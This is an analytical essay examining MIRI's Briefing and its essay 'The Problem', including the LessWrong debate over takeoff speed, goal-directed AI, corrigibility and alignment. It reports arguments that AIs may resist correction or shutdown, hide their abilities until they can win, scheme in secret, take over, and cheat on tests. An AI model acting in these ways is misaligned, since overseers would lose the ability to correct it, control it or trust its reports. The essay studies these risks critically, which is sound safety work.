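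In the old answers, Bensinger doesn't mention human extinction, but he warns that a more capable AI might use force to get what it wants. He was writing for people who might fund MIRI or work on its mathematics, and he gave them reasons to think the work was important and possible. "Some early progress is possible," he wrote. On the new About page, MIRI says its efforts failed to prevent the present emergency.

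The new homepage is much blunter, and its strongest sentences come first. It opens with an AI industry "racing toward a precipice" and then gives extinction as the default consequence of creating superintelligence. Further down, MIRI says extinction is the most likely outcome if somebody builds superintelligence any time soon, with anything like current methods. It calls this a bold claim that it doesn't make lightly. A visitor who reads only the opening lines will miss the conditions, which matter because MIRI does want humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

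### How the Briefing is put together

The web version of the Briefing has fewer than 800 words, compared with around 7,000 in the essay. It starts with a definition of superintelligence, followed by two parts. The first is a prediction that the default consequence of superintelligence is human extinction, and the second is a policy recommendation that people delay its creation "as soon as we can for as long as necessary". Each part has five claims in bold type, with a few sentences of support for each. A reader with one minute can get the whole argument from the bold type alone.

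The opening part begins with a claim about timing, followed by four claims that build on one another. AI companies are releasing systems they don't understand. If such systems become intelligent enough, they will probably develop lasting goals of their own. Developers seem far from being able to choose those goals. A superintelligence without worthwhile goals would very likely cause human extinction, because it would take control of all available resources.

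MIRI supports each step briefly. For the first, it calls today's AI models "akin to black boxes" and describes them in almost the same words Bourgon had used in his statement to senators.

In the second part, MIRI argues that waiting to see what happens would probably kill us, because a superintelligent opponent would hide its abilities until it could win. It also says there are no quick technical fixes. MIRI then asks for a worldwide ban, arguing that oversight by the United States and a few close allies would not be enough, and calls superintelligence "a global suicide bomb" that would kill whoever built it. It recommends building the off-switch now, which would involve identifying the relevant companies, tracking their hardware, and confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. Finally, it says an off-switch can save people only if it reaches far enough and governments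 use it in time.

These arguments suit an official better than a programmer. They use almost no technical vocabulary apart from "deep learning", and the second part is largely about allies, rivals, monitoring and chains of command. MIRI names no scientists, and no organisation except itself and OpenAI. In the essay, by contrast, the staff quoted Hinton, Russell and several researchers inside the AI companies. An official deciding whether to take the matter seriously might have wanted to know that such people were worried.

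Seven of the ten claims end with a "More" link to the longer essay. The claim about timing and the request for a worldwide ban have no such link. The ban is MIRI's largest request, and a policymaker would probably want to know more about it than about anything else on the page. A link to the essay would not have helped much, because its policy section is short and does not explain how countries would negotiate or enforce a ban.

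The Briefing also gives no figure for the risk, so someone who read nothing else could not tell whether "default" meant 60 percent or 95 percent. It hedges most steps in its first part with words such as "likely", "appear" and "seems", and a series of likely steps can have an unlikely conclusion. For example, four steps that are each 80 percent likely, given the ones before, have only about a 41 percent chance of all being true. In the essay, MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon, which shows how strongly they believed each step.

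### The printed version

The printable Briefing, which MIRI (2024) dated September 2024, has the same two parts as the web version and nearly the same sequence of claims, but much of its wording is more colourful and less careful. MIRI wrote that the AI companies had "basically discovered a 'cheat'" that let them release more capable systems without understanding them. It expected a superintelligence's goals to be "hollow and lifeless", and the AI to care no more about people than builders care about the crabgrass on the site of a planned parking lot. None of these phrases is in the web version.

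The web version also better explains why MIRI expects AIs to have lasting goals, which is an important part of the argument. In print, MIRI wrote that humans have wants and make long-term plans for reasons that should also apply to sufficiently smart machines. It didn't explain those reasons, saying that "the computer science of this prediction does not fit into a paragraph," and invited interested readers to inquire further. On the web, MIRI argues that the best way to finish long and complicated tasks in the real world is to keep working around obstacles in steady pursuit of a distant objective. Readers may disagree, but they now have a specific argument to assess.

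Other changes make the claims more cautious. In print, delaying superintelligence "requires" an effective worldwide ban, while on the web it "likely requires" a globally coordinated one. The opening heading instead makes a stronger claim about how likely extinction is, though it drops the claim that the risk is imminent. In September 2024 the heading described superintelligence as posing "an imminent risk of human extinction", and on the website it describes extinction as the default consequence.

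MIRI gives its estimate of timing in three forms. In print, it would be uncomfortable ruling out superintelligence in the next year or two and surprised if it were still several decades away. In the essay, MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human in the next year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it took two decades. The web Briefing gives two or five years as the early dates. These estimates don't contradict each other, but the essay and the web Briefing appeared together, and an official who compared them might wonder which one MIRI meant.

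Several phrases cut from the Briefing survive in the essay, including the crabgrass, now growing on a construction site, and the complaint that companies hammer their AIs into "the apparently-obedient form the public is allowed to see". This suggests that the essay was based on the September text, or on a draft that both texts share, and that the Briefing was rewritten again before the launch. The Briefing's new wording is plainer, which fits the team's worry about sounding like salespeople, although MIRI has not explained the changes.

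The printed version has 25 note numbers but no notes, though the numbers make it look more scholarly than the web version. The "Endnotes" heading is followed only by the address of the Briefing on MIRI's website, and the web Briefing has "More" links instead of numbered notes. A reader who wanted to check note 13, attached to a claim about what OpenAI admits, would have to find the right passage of the essay without help.

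### What the short version left out

The Briefing's paragraph about quick fixes shows most clearly what the writers gave up, because the essay covers the same points one by one.

| The Briefing's claim | What the essay has on the same point |
|---|---|
| OpenAI admits that its main methods of steering AI won't work on superhuman systems | A quotation from OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of a team to solve this problem, and the fact that the company disbanded the team ten months later |
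| Attempts to restrain or deceive a superior intelligence are prone to fail | An AI buried underground with no connections would be safe but useless. When Anthropic altered its Claude model in 2024 to connect every request with the Golden Gate Bridge, it sometimes noticed the contradictions in its replies |
| Plans to align superintelligence using weaker AIs are unsound | Plans to align it using *unaligned* AIs are unsound, with a reference to a MIRI paper on the hazards |
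| A well-funded crash programme would not identify adequate solutions | Few experts can tell a good proposal from a bad one, and the people making proposals have strong incentives to oversell them |
| A safe way forward will probably require a long delay | The work could easily take several generations of researchers |

The Briefing keeps every conclusion, in nearly the same order, but almost none of the evidence. This does little harm to some claims, since most people will accept without an example that it is hard to fool something much cleverer than themselves. The claim about a crash programme needs more support, because many readers will think of the Manhattan Project and assume that enough money and talent can solve anything. MIRI's staff had answered that whoever chose the scientists would already need to know which ideas were good, and that the leaders would have to be willing to reject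 every proposal at first. The Briefing omits this answer, so its sentence on the crash programme is pessimistic without giving a reason.

The writers made the sentence about OpenAI less fair when they shortened it. "Admits" sounds like a reluctant confession, but the company was announcing a plan to find new methods. Including what happened later would have helped MIRI, since the head of the team resigned and complained that OpenAI was giving the team too few resources.

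In the essay and the printed Briefing, MIRI rejects plans to align superintelligence with the help of *unaligned* AIs, which might sabotage the work, but in the web Briefing it rejects plans that use *weaker* AIs. Many researchers hope to make modest AIs trustworthy first and then use them to help align stronger systems. An argument about unaligned helpers doesn't refute that plan unless MIRI also shows that nobody can make the modest AIs trustworthy. The shorter web Briefing therefore makes a broader claim with less support.

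In August 2026 the Briefing had the same wording as in an earlier copy, including the estimate of two or five years and the description of "today's AIs" as mainly good at short tasks. Duleba had wanted material that would stay useful for years, and most of the Briefing's argument could do that. But its forecast is counted from "the present", so it goes out of date unless someone revises it, and the page has no date showing when MIRI made it.

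## The essay's first claim: AI will not stop at human ability

Rob Bensinger wrote most of "The Problem", and Mitchell Howe contributed heavily throughout. Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it, and Duleba oversaw the project. According to the record on MIRI's website, the page dates from 18 December 2024, about two months before the new site opened, and takes 39 minutes to read. MIRI's staff reposted it on LessWrong in August 2025. They said the team had written it independently of the book, and that it should stay useful after the book came out because the book was long and cost money.

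MIRI built the essay on five claims:

1. AI progress will not stop at human ability.
2. A superintelligence will very probably behave as if it has goals.
3. Those goals will very probably be the wrong ones.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.
5. Governments can still prevent this if they act forcefully enough.

The danger is much smaller if the essay's first claim is false. If AI levelled off at about the ability of a good engineer, a misaligned system could still do serious harm, but engineers and other AIs of the same ability would have a fair chance of catching it.

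### Why machines could pass us

Bensinger's team began by arguing from history that once people find a way to automate a mental task, computers usually end up doing it far better and faster than any person. The main example is the board game Go. According to MIRI, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The team also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the game, trained without any games played by people, and was better than any human player within three days.

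Today's chatbots learn largely from text that people wrote, and a system that imitates people might level off at about their ability. A member of MIRI's staff mentioned this in the LessWrong comments as a possible natural reason for a wall near the human level. AlphaGo Zero had nobody to imitate, so machine learning in general has no ceiling there, at least where a program can check its own results. But Go suits machines unusually well, because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules determine who won. A commenter called Sinclair thought that language models do best where good data are plentiful and feedback is quick, as in programming, and would struggle in most sciences, especially new ones.

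The next argument is about hardware. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and computers can have much larger memories, though they use far more energy. Later in the essay, Bensinger's team imagines an AI thinking ten thousand times faster than a person. The comparison between transistors and neurons is weaker evidence about the speed of thought than it looks, because a computer may need an enormous number of switchings to produce a single word. Better evidence is the team's observation that existing systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than people do. The team saw no reason for that advantage to disappear when the systems also become as clever as the best scientists.

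Biology also limits people in ways that don't apply to machines. Evolution never shaped the brain for science, and most people are bad at something as basic as mental arithmetic. The team's example of a biological limit was the birth canal, which held back the evolution of larger brains because it can only widen so far before it interferes with walking upright. An AI developer who wants ten times as much computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips.

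Readers objected to both halves of this argument. One pointed out that the birth canal doesn't limit the size of an adult brain, because the skull grows a lot after birth, and suggested energy use and head weight as the real constraints. Another wrote that simply adding ten times the computing power no longer works, so nobody does it any more. A staff member answered that the sentence was about what had sometimes been possible, and that any new method is likely to leave room for scaling something up again. These corrections don't weaken the argument much, because a data centre would escape the brain's limit even if that limit came from energy use instead of the birth canal.

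### The feedback loop

The remaining argument is that AI could improve AI. Developers can copy, edit and update a digital system even after releasing it, so an AI that is good at AI research could help build a better one, which would be even better at that research. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Simple arithmetic shows why people disagree about how explosive a feedback loop in AI research would be. If a laboratory needs twelve months to build a new AI, and each new AI doubles the speed of its research, the next one takes six months, the one after that three, and so on. However many generations follow, the total never exceeds two years. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the one before, the two effects cancel, and the laboratory keeps producing one new AI a year. The outcome depends on whether research speeds up faster than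 it gets harder, and Bensinger's team gave no estimate of this. In the fourth part of the essay, they only warned that people underestimate such loops and noted that programmers already used AI to speed up software development, including AI research.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion recommended two analyses of *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence: the takeoff forecast that accompanies the scenario *AI 2027* and a report from the research organisation Forethought. According to one commenter, both assume that takeoff would last many years at the current pace, then argue that AI would shorten it by taking over the research. The commenter said this seemed an important reason to expect rapid progress, but that nobody in the discussion had yet raised it.

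Sinclair doubted that any such loop was running. In August 2025, Sinclair wrote that language models were improving at a fairly predictable rate and that their contribution to AI research fed back into their own improvement only on "long human time-scales". A MIRI staff member was also cautious. They weren't committed to a fast takeoff or especially convinced that language models would set one off. If the models didn't improve much beyond their level at the time, this person saw about a 70 percent chance that they would speed up the founding of some new approach to AI by at most two or three times.

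### When it might happen

The early end of MIRI's forecast in the essay, a year or two, has now more or less passed. This is weak evidence against the forecast, since the staff only declined to rule out a date that early. The forecast could fail only if its late end also passed, and even then the staff would be no more than moderately surprised.

The essay gives few reasons for these dates, but it contains a good deal of testimony from prominent people in the field. Hinton had once suggested a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within twenty years, and in April 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was above 50 percent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told an interviewer that AI Safety Level 4 could arrive "anywhere from 2025 to 2028". This category in his company's safety rules covers, for example, an AI able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown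 indefinitely. These quotations show that MIRI isn't alone in being worried, but they are much weaker evidence about limits on AI ability or about dates, and Hinton's two figures are too far apart for either to be much use.

One commenter found MIRI convincing about what would follow an intelligence explosion but not about whether one was near. The commenter wanted to know how many more inventions as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, superintelligence would need. Yudkowsky had guessed between none and two, and the commenter had no better basis for a guess. A staff member replied that forecasters usually extend the trend in what AI can do, assuming that inventions will keep arriving as they have before, rather than count the inventions still needed. The staff member acknowledged that this method is weak because it treats a series of human decisions and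 accidents like the path of an asteroid.

### "As soon as AI can do X at all"

In the first part of the essay, the staff concluded only that AI is much less likely to get stuck for a long time at the level of the best scientists and engineers. In the fourth part they made a much stronger claim, that "as soon as AI can do X at all (or very soon afterwards)", it "vastly outstrips any human's ability to do X". They called this pattern so common that it was barely worth mentioning, and said it would be incredibly strange if it broke for science and engineering.

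Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, quoted this passage under MIRI's post and asked, "Citation needed?" He thought it was false so far for Go, chess, mathematics, essays, computer code, recognising dogs in pictures and shopping on the web. He wrote that it would be mostly true of Go if the time were measured from when a program could first beat one of the top thousand professionals, but that this is an odd definition of being able to play at all.

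A member of MIRI's staff answered that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic" and set out a rough history that largely supported Greenblatt.

| Task | When AI could do it "at all" | When AI was far better than people |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Mid-1960s | About 40 years later |
| Go | 2009 | 2017, with AlphaGo Zero |
| Spotting a dog in a picture | 2012 | About 2017 |
| Essays, code, buying things online | Around 2020 | Not yet, in August 2025 |

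The staff member still thought the passage's point was sound, though poorly made. Many people assume that skilled humans are near the limit of what is possible, so they underestimate how far a machine might surpass them. Greenblatt agreed that this mistake is common and important.

The staff member also tried to defend the original wording, which was partly about "narrow domains". Suppose someone needs a program that spots dogs with fewer than one error in ten, when a careful person makes about one in twenty. The best program of 2012 couldn't do the job. A program from 2014 or 2015 could, and it was immediately faster and cheaper than a person and never got bored. When the task is defined this narrowly, the jump is sudden. Greenblatt replied that hardly anyone would read the sentence that way. The sentence refers to "every skill" and ends with science and engineering, and MIRI's staff normally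 argue that AI will be far more *able* than people, which is different from being cheaper.

The staff member had offered Go as another sudden jump, with programs going straight from useless training partners to better ones than any human. Another commenter corrected this from experience. By 2011 a program called Zen was better than the vast majority of hobbyists, and by 2014 even people preparing to turn professional could usefully practise with a program. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016. Bensinger's team was about right that AI crossed the *professional* range in roughly a year, but left out the years it had spent among strong amateurs. The commenter added that with more money at stake, companies would have built strong programs earlier, and the crossing would probably have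 taken longer.

People could also beat superhuman Go programs with strategies that researchers at FAR, an AI safety organisation, had found using other AIs. One commenter thought the programmers had fixed the best-known weakness fairly quickly. A MIRI staff member said that people borrowing strategies from another AI shouldn't change anyone's idea of what "superhuman" means. That is reasonable as a definition, but it would be useful to know whether a superintelligence would have similar weaknesses.

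### How long machines have taken to cross the human range

Greenblatt had asked whether MIRI could really mean "within 10 years, often within just a few years" by "very soon afterwards". The research group AI Impacts has studied how long machines take to get from weak human performance to the best human performance, and a commenter who knew its findings thought that timescale described them fairly. The commenter also had figures for technologies other than AI, which typically took much longer, but doubted that they meant much because most progress used to be slower.

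An earlier reading of the group's data was less favourable to MIRI. In his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander wrote that computers had taken decades, in one field after another, to get from mediocre human ability to genius. This puzzled him because he also found Yudkowsky's opposing argument plausible. Yudkowsky thinks that on a scale of all possible minds, a mouse is far below a dull person, who is almost next to Einstein. An AI that had climbed from mouse to dull person should therefore pass Einstein almost at once.

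Katja Grace of AI Impacts had proposed a way to reconcile them. Human brains are almost identical compared with animal brains or other possible brains, which might suggest that crossing the human range takes little engineering. But she thought people could still differ a good deal in performance, however hard it is to improve the basic design. Slate Star Codex lists this theory under "mutational load", the stock of slightly harmful mutations that everyone carries. A car with a faulty engine may go half as fast as another car of the same design. The performance gap between a poor chess player and a champion might therefore be large, and a machine might take years to cross it.

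The two accounts of AI Impacts' data differ several-fold, perhaps because the 2017 one rests on older cases such as chess, or because people disagree about where the human range begins. Neither account supports "as soon as". Ten years is also a short time for governments, which could easily take that long to negotiate and enforce a worldwide treaty.

More recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A MIRI staff member recommended its paper on time horizons in the thread. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026 METR put it at three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the recent values by up to 20 percent. By May 2026 one model had reached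 at least 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements beyond that length unreliable.

METR also estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, an AI would need a little under two years to go from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a working month. This extrapolation has the faults the staff member described, and succeeding half the time on METR's tasks isn't the same as being good at everything a person does. The trend still looks closer to Greenblatt's version of events than to the disputed sentence, since the models have spent years passing through the range. But it has been only a few years, and someone who expected decades would have been much further off.

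### Would a few years help?

After a MIRI staff member offered to change the sentence to say that people usually can't compete "within just a handful of years", another critic pointed out that this would change much more than the tone. If AIs about as good as people exist for several years before superintelligence, everyone will have seen by the time it arrives that AI is a very big deal. Researchers will be able to study misalignment in systems that can't yet overpower anyone, and to put large numbers of AIs to work on alignment. They might also use weaker AIs they trust to guard against stronger ones they don't. The critic thought it especially bad to exaggerate here because MIRI and other people worried about AI disagree most about speed. This critic still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 percent.

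The staff member asked whether a three-year window would change the conclusion. A critic answered that it made takeover about three times less likely.

Greenblatt considered a company whose AIs are better than top human experts at research and sincerely try to do what the company wants. He guessed these AIs, each thinking at fifty times human speed, could do about three million person-years of work a year. If the company gave a fifth of this work to alignment, two months would produce roughly what ten thousand leading experts could do in eight years. He thought things would probably turn out fine, even though the company would be using the other four fifths to make AI more capable.

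The weakness in Greenblatt's argument is the word "sincerely". A staff member replied that he had assumed the point in dispute by starting with aligned AIs. Greenblatt agreed that this was where they disagreed, and estimated a roughly 40 percent chance that the AIs would secretly scheme if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. A long window therefore helps only if the AIs in it are trustworthy or people can make them so, which depends on whether the essay's claims about goals are right.

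Staff members gave other reasons for doubting that a window would save anyone. One thought the hopeful stories were each far-fetched and would probably all fail together, and that the optimists were too confident about what the window would look like. Yudkowsky argued that there is still a first critical try, however slowly AI improves. A LessWrong reader who agreed with Greenblatt about the exaggeration wasn't much more hopeful even with two to five years of slightly superhuman AI.

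Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood, also thought an honest description of the danger had to mention the two years with human-level AI. Even if MIRI was right that two years wouldn't be enough, many thoughtful readers would disagree. He compared leaving them out to warning that an enemy will land on America's east coast when you think the west coast is just as likely. The warning describes the invasion badly, even though the advice to enlarge the army may be right either way.

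A staff member answered that they weren't sure the west coast was any better, and that the audience didn't know any geography. They said takeoff speed was Shlegeris's main objection but not a common one among the essay's intended readers, and that a brief introduction couldn't answer everybody. They were about 70 percent confident that most of the essay would also hold for a slow takeoff, though nobody had edited it with that in mind. Shlegeris thought ordinary readers could easily understand the difference between a few years of human-level AI and a superintelligence that appears suddenly. He seems to be right, and explaining the difference would have taken a paragraph.

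Another reader, reviewing the essay on a personal blog, thought that people might stop at the human level on purpose. The reviewer argued that an AI about as clever as Elon Musk would have reasons to fear a smarter successor with different goals, and might warn its developers or sabotage their work. The reviewer also expected a halt to become easier politically as AI approached human ability, since much of the resistance comes from voters and politicians who think AI is mostly hype. In a different exchange, a MIRI staff member said that the period when AI nears human ability would be the hardest time to get a pause. Public alarm may well grow, as the reviewer expected, but so would the companies' profits and the economy's dependence on AI, as Bensinger's team had warned in the essay.

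### What MIRI changed

One commenter gave an example of exaggeration backfiring. An AI safety advocate was talking to people who believed AI couldn't put three logical steps together, and told them the newest systems had reached "PhD level". The audience objected at once. The advocate had to explain that this meant PhD-level scores on certain narrow tests, and never got round to correcting the audience's original mistake.

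The staff member who had called the passage hyperbolic became more convinced that it needed rewriting, and Greenblatt thought the proposed replacement was reasonable. Asked whether the essay could still change, a colleague said that they had already made some edits in response to comments. Further changes were slow because many people had a say, and those people were also preparing to launch a book in six weeks. Greenblatt's was the only substantive comment so far that this colleague thought justified asking for a change.

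MIRI last changed the essay on its own website on 9 December 2025. In the passage on Go and protein structure, the LessWrong version describes AI as "vastly surpassing" human abilities and AlphaGo Zero as "vastly more capable" than any human player. The website version has both phrases without "vastly". It is unclear which wording came first, so the difference may or may not be a response to the critics.

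Howe's rules forbid MIRI's writers from using arguments they know are weak. The sentence Greenblatt quoted was still in the LessWrong version in March 2026, seven months after a staff member called it hyperbolic.

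## The essay's second claim: superintelligence will pursue goals nobody chose

Greenblatt's hopes for the years before superintelligence depended on AIs that sincerely try to do what their makers want. In the second and third parts of "The Problem", Bensinger's team argued that developers are nowhere near being able to build a superintelligence like that. They gave five reasons:

1. An AI that can finish long and complicated tasks will pursue its goals stubbornly.
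2. It will therefore resist people who try to correct it or switch it off.
3. Developers grow an AI by training it, and cannot see what goals it has ended up with.
4. Training shapes how the AI behaves, but does not make it care about what its developers care about.
5. Developers must get a superintelligence's goals right the first time, because they will not survive a mistake.

Incidents in 2026 gave good evidence of the stubbornness, and the people who study the insides of AI systems admit they don't understand how these systems work. The other three reasons depend mainly on comparisons with evolution, a tiger and a dragon, and on experiments with systems much weaker than a superintelligence.

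### Why long tasks need stubbornness

MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean that an AI keeps changing the world in ways that bring about one particular long-term result, whether or not it feels anything. Its example is Stockfish, the chess program from Yudkowsky's TED talk. Stockfish never stops trying to win, whatever its opponent does, and it never goes easy on anyone out of pity. But it readily changes how it pursues the win, finding a new plan if the opponent blocks one and preparing for obstacles long before they appear.

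One reader thought the word "goal" would mislead people, because it comes from biology and suggests inner wants. A staff member agreed that the chess engine Stockfish doesn't want to win the way a person wants pizza. It still plays like a very strong player who desperately wants to win, and English has few words for this that don't also suggest a human mind.

Unlike chess, which has fixed rules, the real world keeps producing problems that nobody planned for. Suppose a company asks an AI to open a factory abroad, but the main supplier goes bankrupt, the permit is late, and the delivery-tracking software stops working. To succeed, the AI needs both the skill to get round these obstacles and a tendency to keep using that skill until the factory is running. Bensinger's team concluded that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour.

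According to MIRI, ChatGPT didn't seem to be after anything, unlike the chess engine Stockfish, and this was connected to its weakness at long tasks, such as large engineering projects and long series of novels with careful foreshadowing. MIRI expects companies to build AI that can do long tasks because customers will pay for it, and expects that AI to look more goal-oriented as it improves. As evidence, the essay cites OpenAI's o1, which did more long-term planning than earlier language models and also acted more tenaciously.

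The danger comes from what a stubborn system treats as an obstacle. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. Someone who tries to give the AI a different goal is also an obstacle, because the ball is less likely to reach the top if the AI stops working on it. So is someone who tries to switch the AI off, since the AI can work out, without any fear of death, that it can't push the ball while it is off.

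MIRI's case that a system would resist changes to its goals comes from reasoning about what the system would do if it understood its own situation. Stockfish doesn't illustrate this, because it has no model of its programmers and so can't resist them. A reader pointed out that a programmer could change Stockfish to aim for the narrowest possible defeat, and it would then pursue that goal just as hard.

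Another reader asked why developers couldn't build an AI that expects its goal to change, since a footballer can score even when someone is moving the goalposts. A staff member replied that this is the problem of corrigibility, which Soares had written about in 2015, and that researchers still don't know how to define it formally. The staff member added that current AIs resist changes to their goals, so today's methods appear to produce this resistance by default.

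The blog review that doubted whether AI would rush past the human level, *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), is more hopeful about this. The reviewer thought corrigibility looks impossible only because researchers have tried to combine it with conflicting goals, and preferred Max Harms's proposal to make it the AI's only basic goal. An AI that had this goal roughly right would help its developers get it exactly right, so a small error at the start might not be fatal. The reviewer also liked Eric Drexler's idea of limiting AI systems to short-term tasks, like tools. They were about 70 percent confident that the field already has the basic ideas it needs, and thought much of the remaining work was to tell the good ideas from the bad ones. This is much more optimistic than MIRI's estimate of several generations, and neither side has built anything that would settle the disagreement.

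### The stadium builder

*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* (August 2025) raises a more technical objection. It opens with a joke about probability, in which you guess how many children a stranger has. The reasoning goes that the answer is a whole number that fits in 32 bits of computer memory, and almost all such numbers are above one million, so the stranger probably has more than a million children. The mistake is to replace a precise description, "a number of children", with a vaguer one, "a number", and then reason from the vaguer one.

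The critic accused MIRI of doing the same. An AI that builds football stadiums by itself will do many things that look goal-directed, such as replacing unreliable suppliers, negotiating with planners, and refusing to spend the whole budget on a statue. MIRI then says that goal-directed agents tend to remove threats to themselves, so the stadium builder probably will too. But someone can picture every step of building a stadium without the AI attacking anyone who might switch it off. The critic thought MIRI's conclusion followed only if readers forgot that the AI was a stadium builder.

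Defenders of MIRI said the example was too easy. People already know how to build a stadium and can check the result, so a company could build the AI from smaller systems whose behaviour it understands. Nobody could do this for ending all disease or freeing the people of North Korea, because nobody knows the steps. The critic agreed that North Korea was riskier, but thought that ending disease would still come down to very good science, negotiation, project management and office politics. Another defender noted that the job of building a stadium ends when it opens. An AI asked to run the stadium for the highest possible income would never finish, and it could always earn more by controlling more of the economy.

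One defender tried algebra. Let Y be all agents that act on goals, and let X be the AIs that carry out long tasks, which are a part of Y. Let A mean that an agent tries to remove threats. Then

P(X given Y) ≤ P(not A given Y) ÷ P(not A given X).

Suppose that 99 percent of goal-directed agents remove threats, but only half of the AIs that carry out long tasks do. By the formula, these AIs can make up at most 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 2 percent, of all goal-directed agents. MIRI's shortcut is therefore badly misleading only if AIs that do long tasks are rare among goal-directed agents, and the defender thought they were typical. The critic replied that they could easily be rare, since the class of all possible goal-directed agents is enormous and vague, and AIs that do any particular list of jobs would be a tiny part of it. The algebra is correct, but it can't settle the argument because nobody knows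 how to count possible agents.

The critic suggested two ways to repair MIRI's argument. First, an AI that works under attack, for example in a war, would need to remove threats, although an AI that fights off hackers need not fight off its own managers. Second, a sufficiently clever AI might pick up the habits of goal-directed agents in general, including ones its job doesn't require. The critic doubted this second claim and wanted MIRI to argue for it openly. In 2025, AI coding systems clearly aimed to write code that passed its tests, and sometimes cheated to do it. A system that put passing above everything else might also talk users into easier specifications or quietly lower the requirements. The critic had used these systems a lot and had never seen them do either.

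This is a fair challenge to the step from stubbornness to resistance. It is a weaker challenge to the claim of stubbornness itself, since the stadium builder needs to be very stubborn.

### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

Stubbornness would be welcome in an AI with good goals. MIRI's staff used two terms from a paper by Hubinger and colleagues for the ways developers could fail to give an AI good goals.

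*Outer alignment* is the problem of choosing the right goal to train for. King Midas and the call centre that paid its staff by the number of calls both chose the wrong goal.

*Inner alignment* is the problem of getting the chosen goal into the AI. Suppose a developer trains a robot to find its way out of mazes and rewards it only for reaching the exit, which is exactly what the developer wants. In every training maze, the exit door happens to be green. The robot may have learned to look for exits or for green things, and nobody will know which until it meets a maze that also contains something else green, such as a cupboard.

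Bensinger's team considered inner alignment the more fundamental problem. Developers train a network by adjusting it to do better on a *loss function*, a formula that scores only what the network does. A robot that seeks exits and a robot that seeks green things get the same score in every training maze, so the score gives no basis for favouring one over the other. Developers also cannot reliably inspect the finished network to find out which goal it has.

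Bourgon had told the senators much the same, and Hinton, on *60 Minutes*, compared designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. Researchers in *interpretability* try to understand neural networks by working out what their parts do. MIRI's staff quoted two of them from June 2024. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought it "quite accurate" to say that nobody understands how neural networks work, and Neel Nanda, who leads this research at Google DeepMind, said it was absurd to treat progress in the field as a sign that the problem was under control. Their remarks are credible because people seldom play down the success of their own work. The remarks are more than two years old, but the situation had not changed completely by September 2026. When Anthropic's researchers used interpretability to check whether one of their models believed what it was writing, they reported only that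 the results "weakly suggested" a mismatch in some cases.

MIRI doubts that better tools would be enough. It expects no separate part of the network to contain the bad behaviour, because an AI that can work around a bankrupt supplier could use the same ability to get around a supervisor. Behaviour that looks like power-seeking in one situation would be "good hustle" in another. If developers retrain an AI whenever they see it reasoning about something dangerous, the AI may still reason about it where they can't see.

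One reader thought MIRI was wrong to treat all goals as equally hard to instil. A superintelligence told to gather as much power as it safely could would readily comply, the reader argued, because power is useful for almost any goal. The reader added that superintelligences might also adopt, for their own reasons, a goal that is good for people, such as care for all sentient beings. Someone who did some work for MIRI replied that the reader was assuming people could tell a superintelligence anything, when nobody can predict what an instruction will produce inside it. But the reader had agreed that the instruction would make no difference. The example does show that some goals are easier to instil than others, but the easy one here is the one MIRI fears most, and the reader gave no reason to expect that a good one would be easy too.

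### Junk food, tigers and dogs

Bensinger's team predicted that training would leave an AI pursuing "unpredictable proxies" of what its developers had trained it to do. The green doors in the maze are one such proxy. Their real-world example was human evolution, which favoured people who passed on more of their genes and gave them, among other things, a liking for sweet and fatty food. For most of history this taste was a good guide to nourishing food, but since people invented junk food, it has made them ill. Evolution had one simple target but produced creatures that care about many other things, and the gap widened when those creatures became clever enough to change their surroundings.

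A commenter denied that genetic fitness is simple or exact, and thought it arguably isn't a loss function at all. If fitness is a muddled target, the muddled result of selecting for it is less surprising. MIRI's staff had already granted that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but they thought the two were alike in the way that matters, because both find simple solutions that are just good enough and then build on them.

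A larger weakness of the comparison is that nobody supervised human evolution, so nobody noticed early humans' taste for sugar and selected against it. AI developers can test a network in thousands of situations, alter the training and try again, which is how they would discover that their robot likes green cupboards. MIRI answers that this works only for problems that show up in tests and that developers survive.

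The tiger illustrates what MIRI thinks is wrong with the main training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate an AI's answers, and training pushes the AI towards answers that people are likely to rate highly. A trainer can teach a tiger not to eat him in much the same way. The tiger learns to connect certain behaviour with certain results, but it doesn't come to care whether the trainer lives. It may attack if he forgets to feed it. A slightly smarter tiger might attack even when it isn't hungry, because it would realise that the whip would stop if the trainer were dead.

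*Comments on MIRI's The Problem* suggests that dog training is a slightly better guide to the next few years of AI. People have a much better record with dogs, whose loyalty often carries over to situations they weren't trained for. The reviewer doesn't think this is enough to make anyone safe. Dogs also owe much of their loyalty to thousands of years of breeding, and they have never been in a position to take over.

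These comparisons help explain how training could go wrong, but they can't show how often it would. Humans are a single case, and a reader who thinks of dogs will reach a different estimate from one who thinks of tigers. MIRI needs a high estimate because it claims that a superintelligence will *very probably* have the wrong goals.

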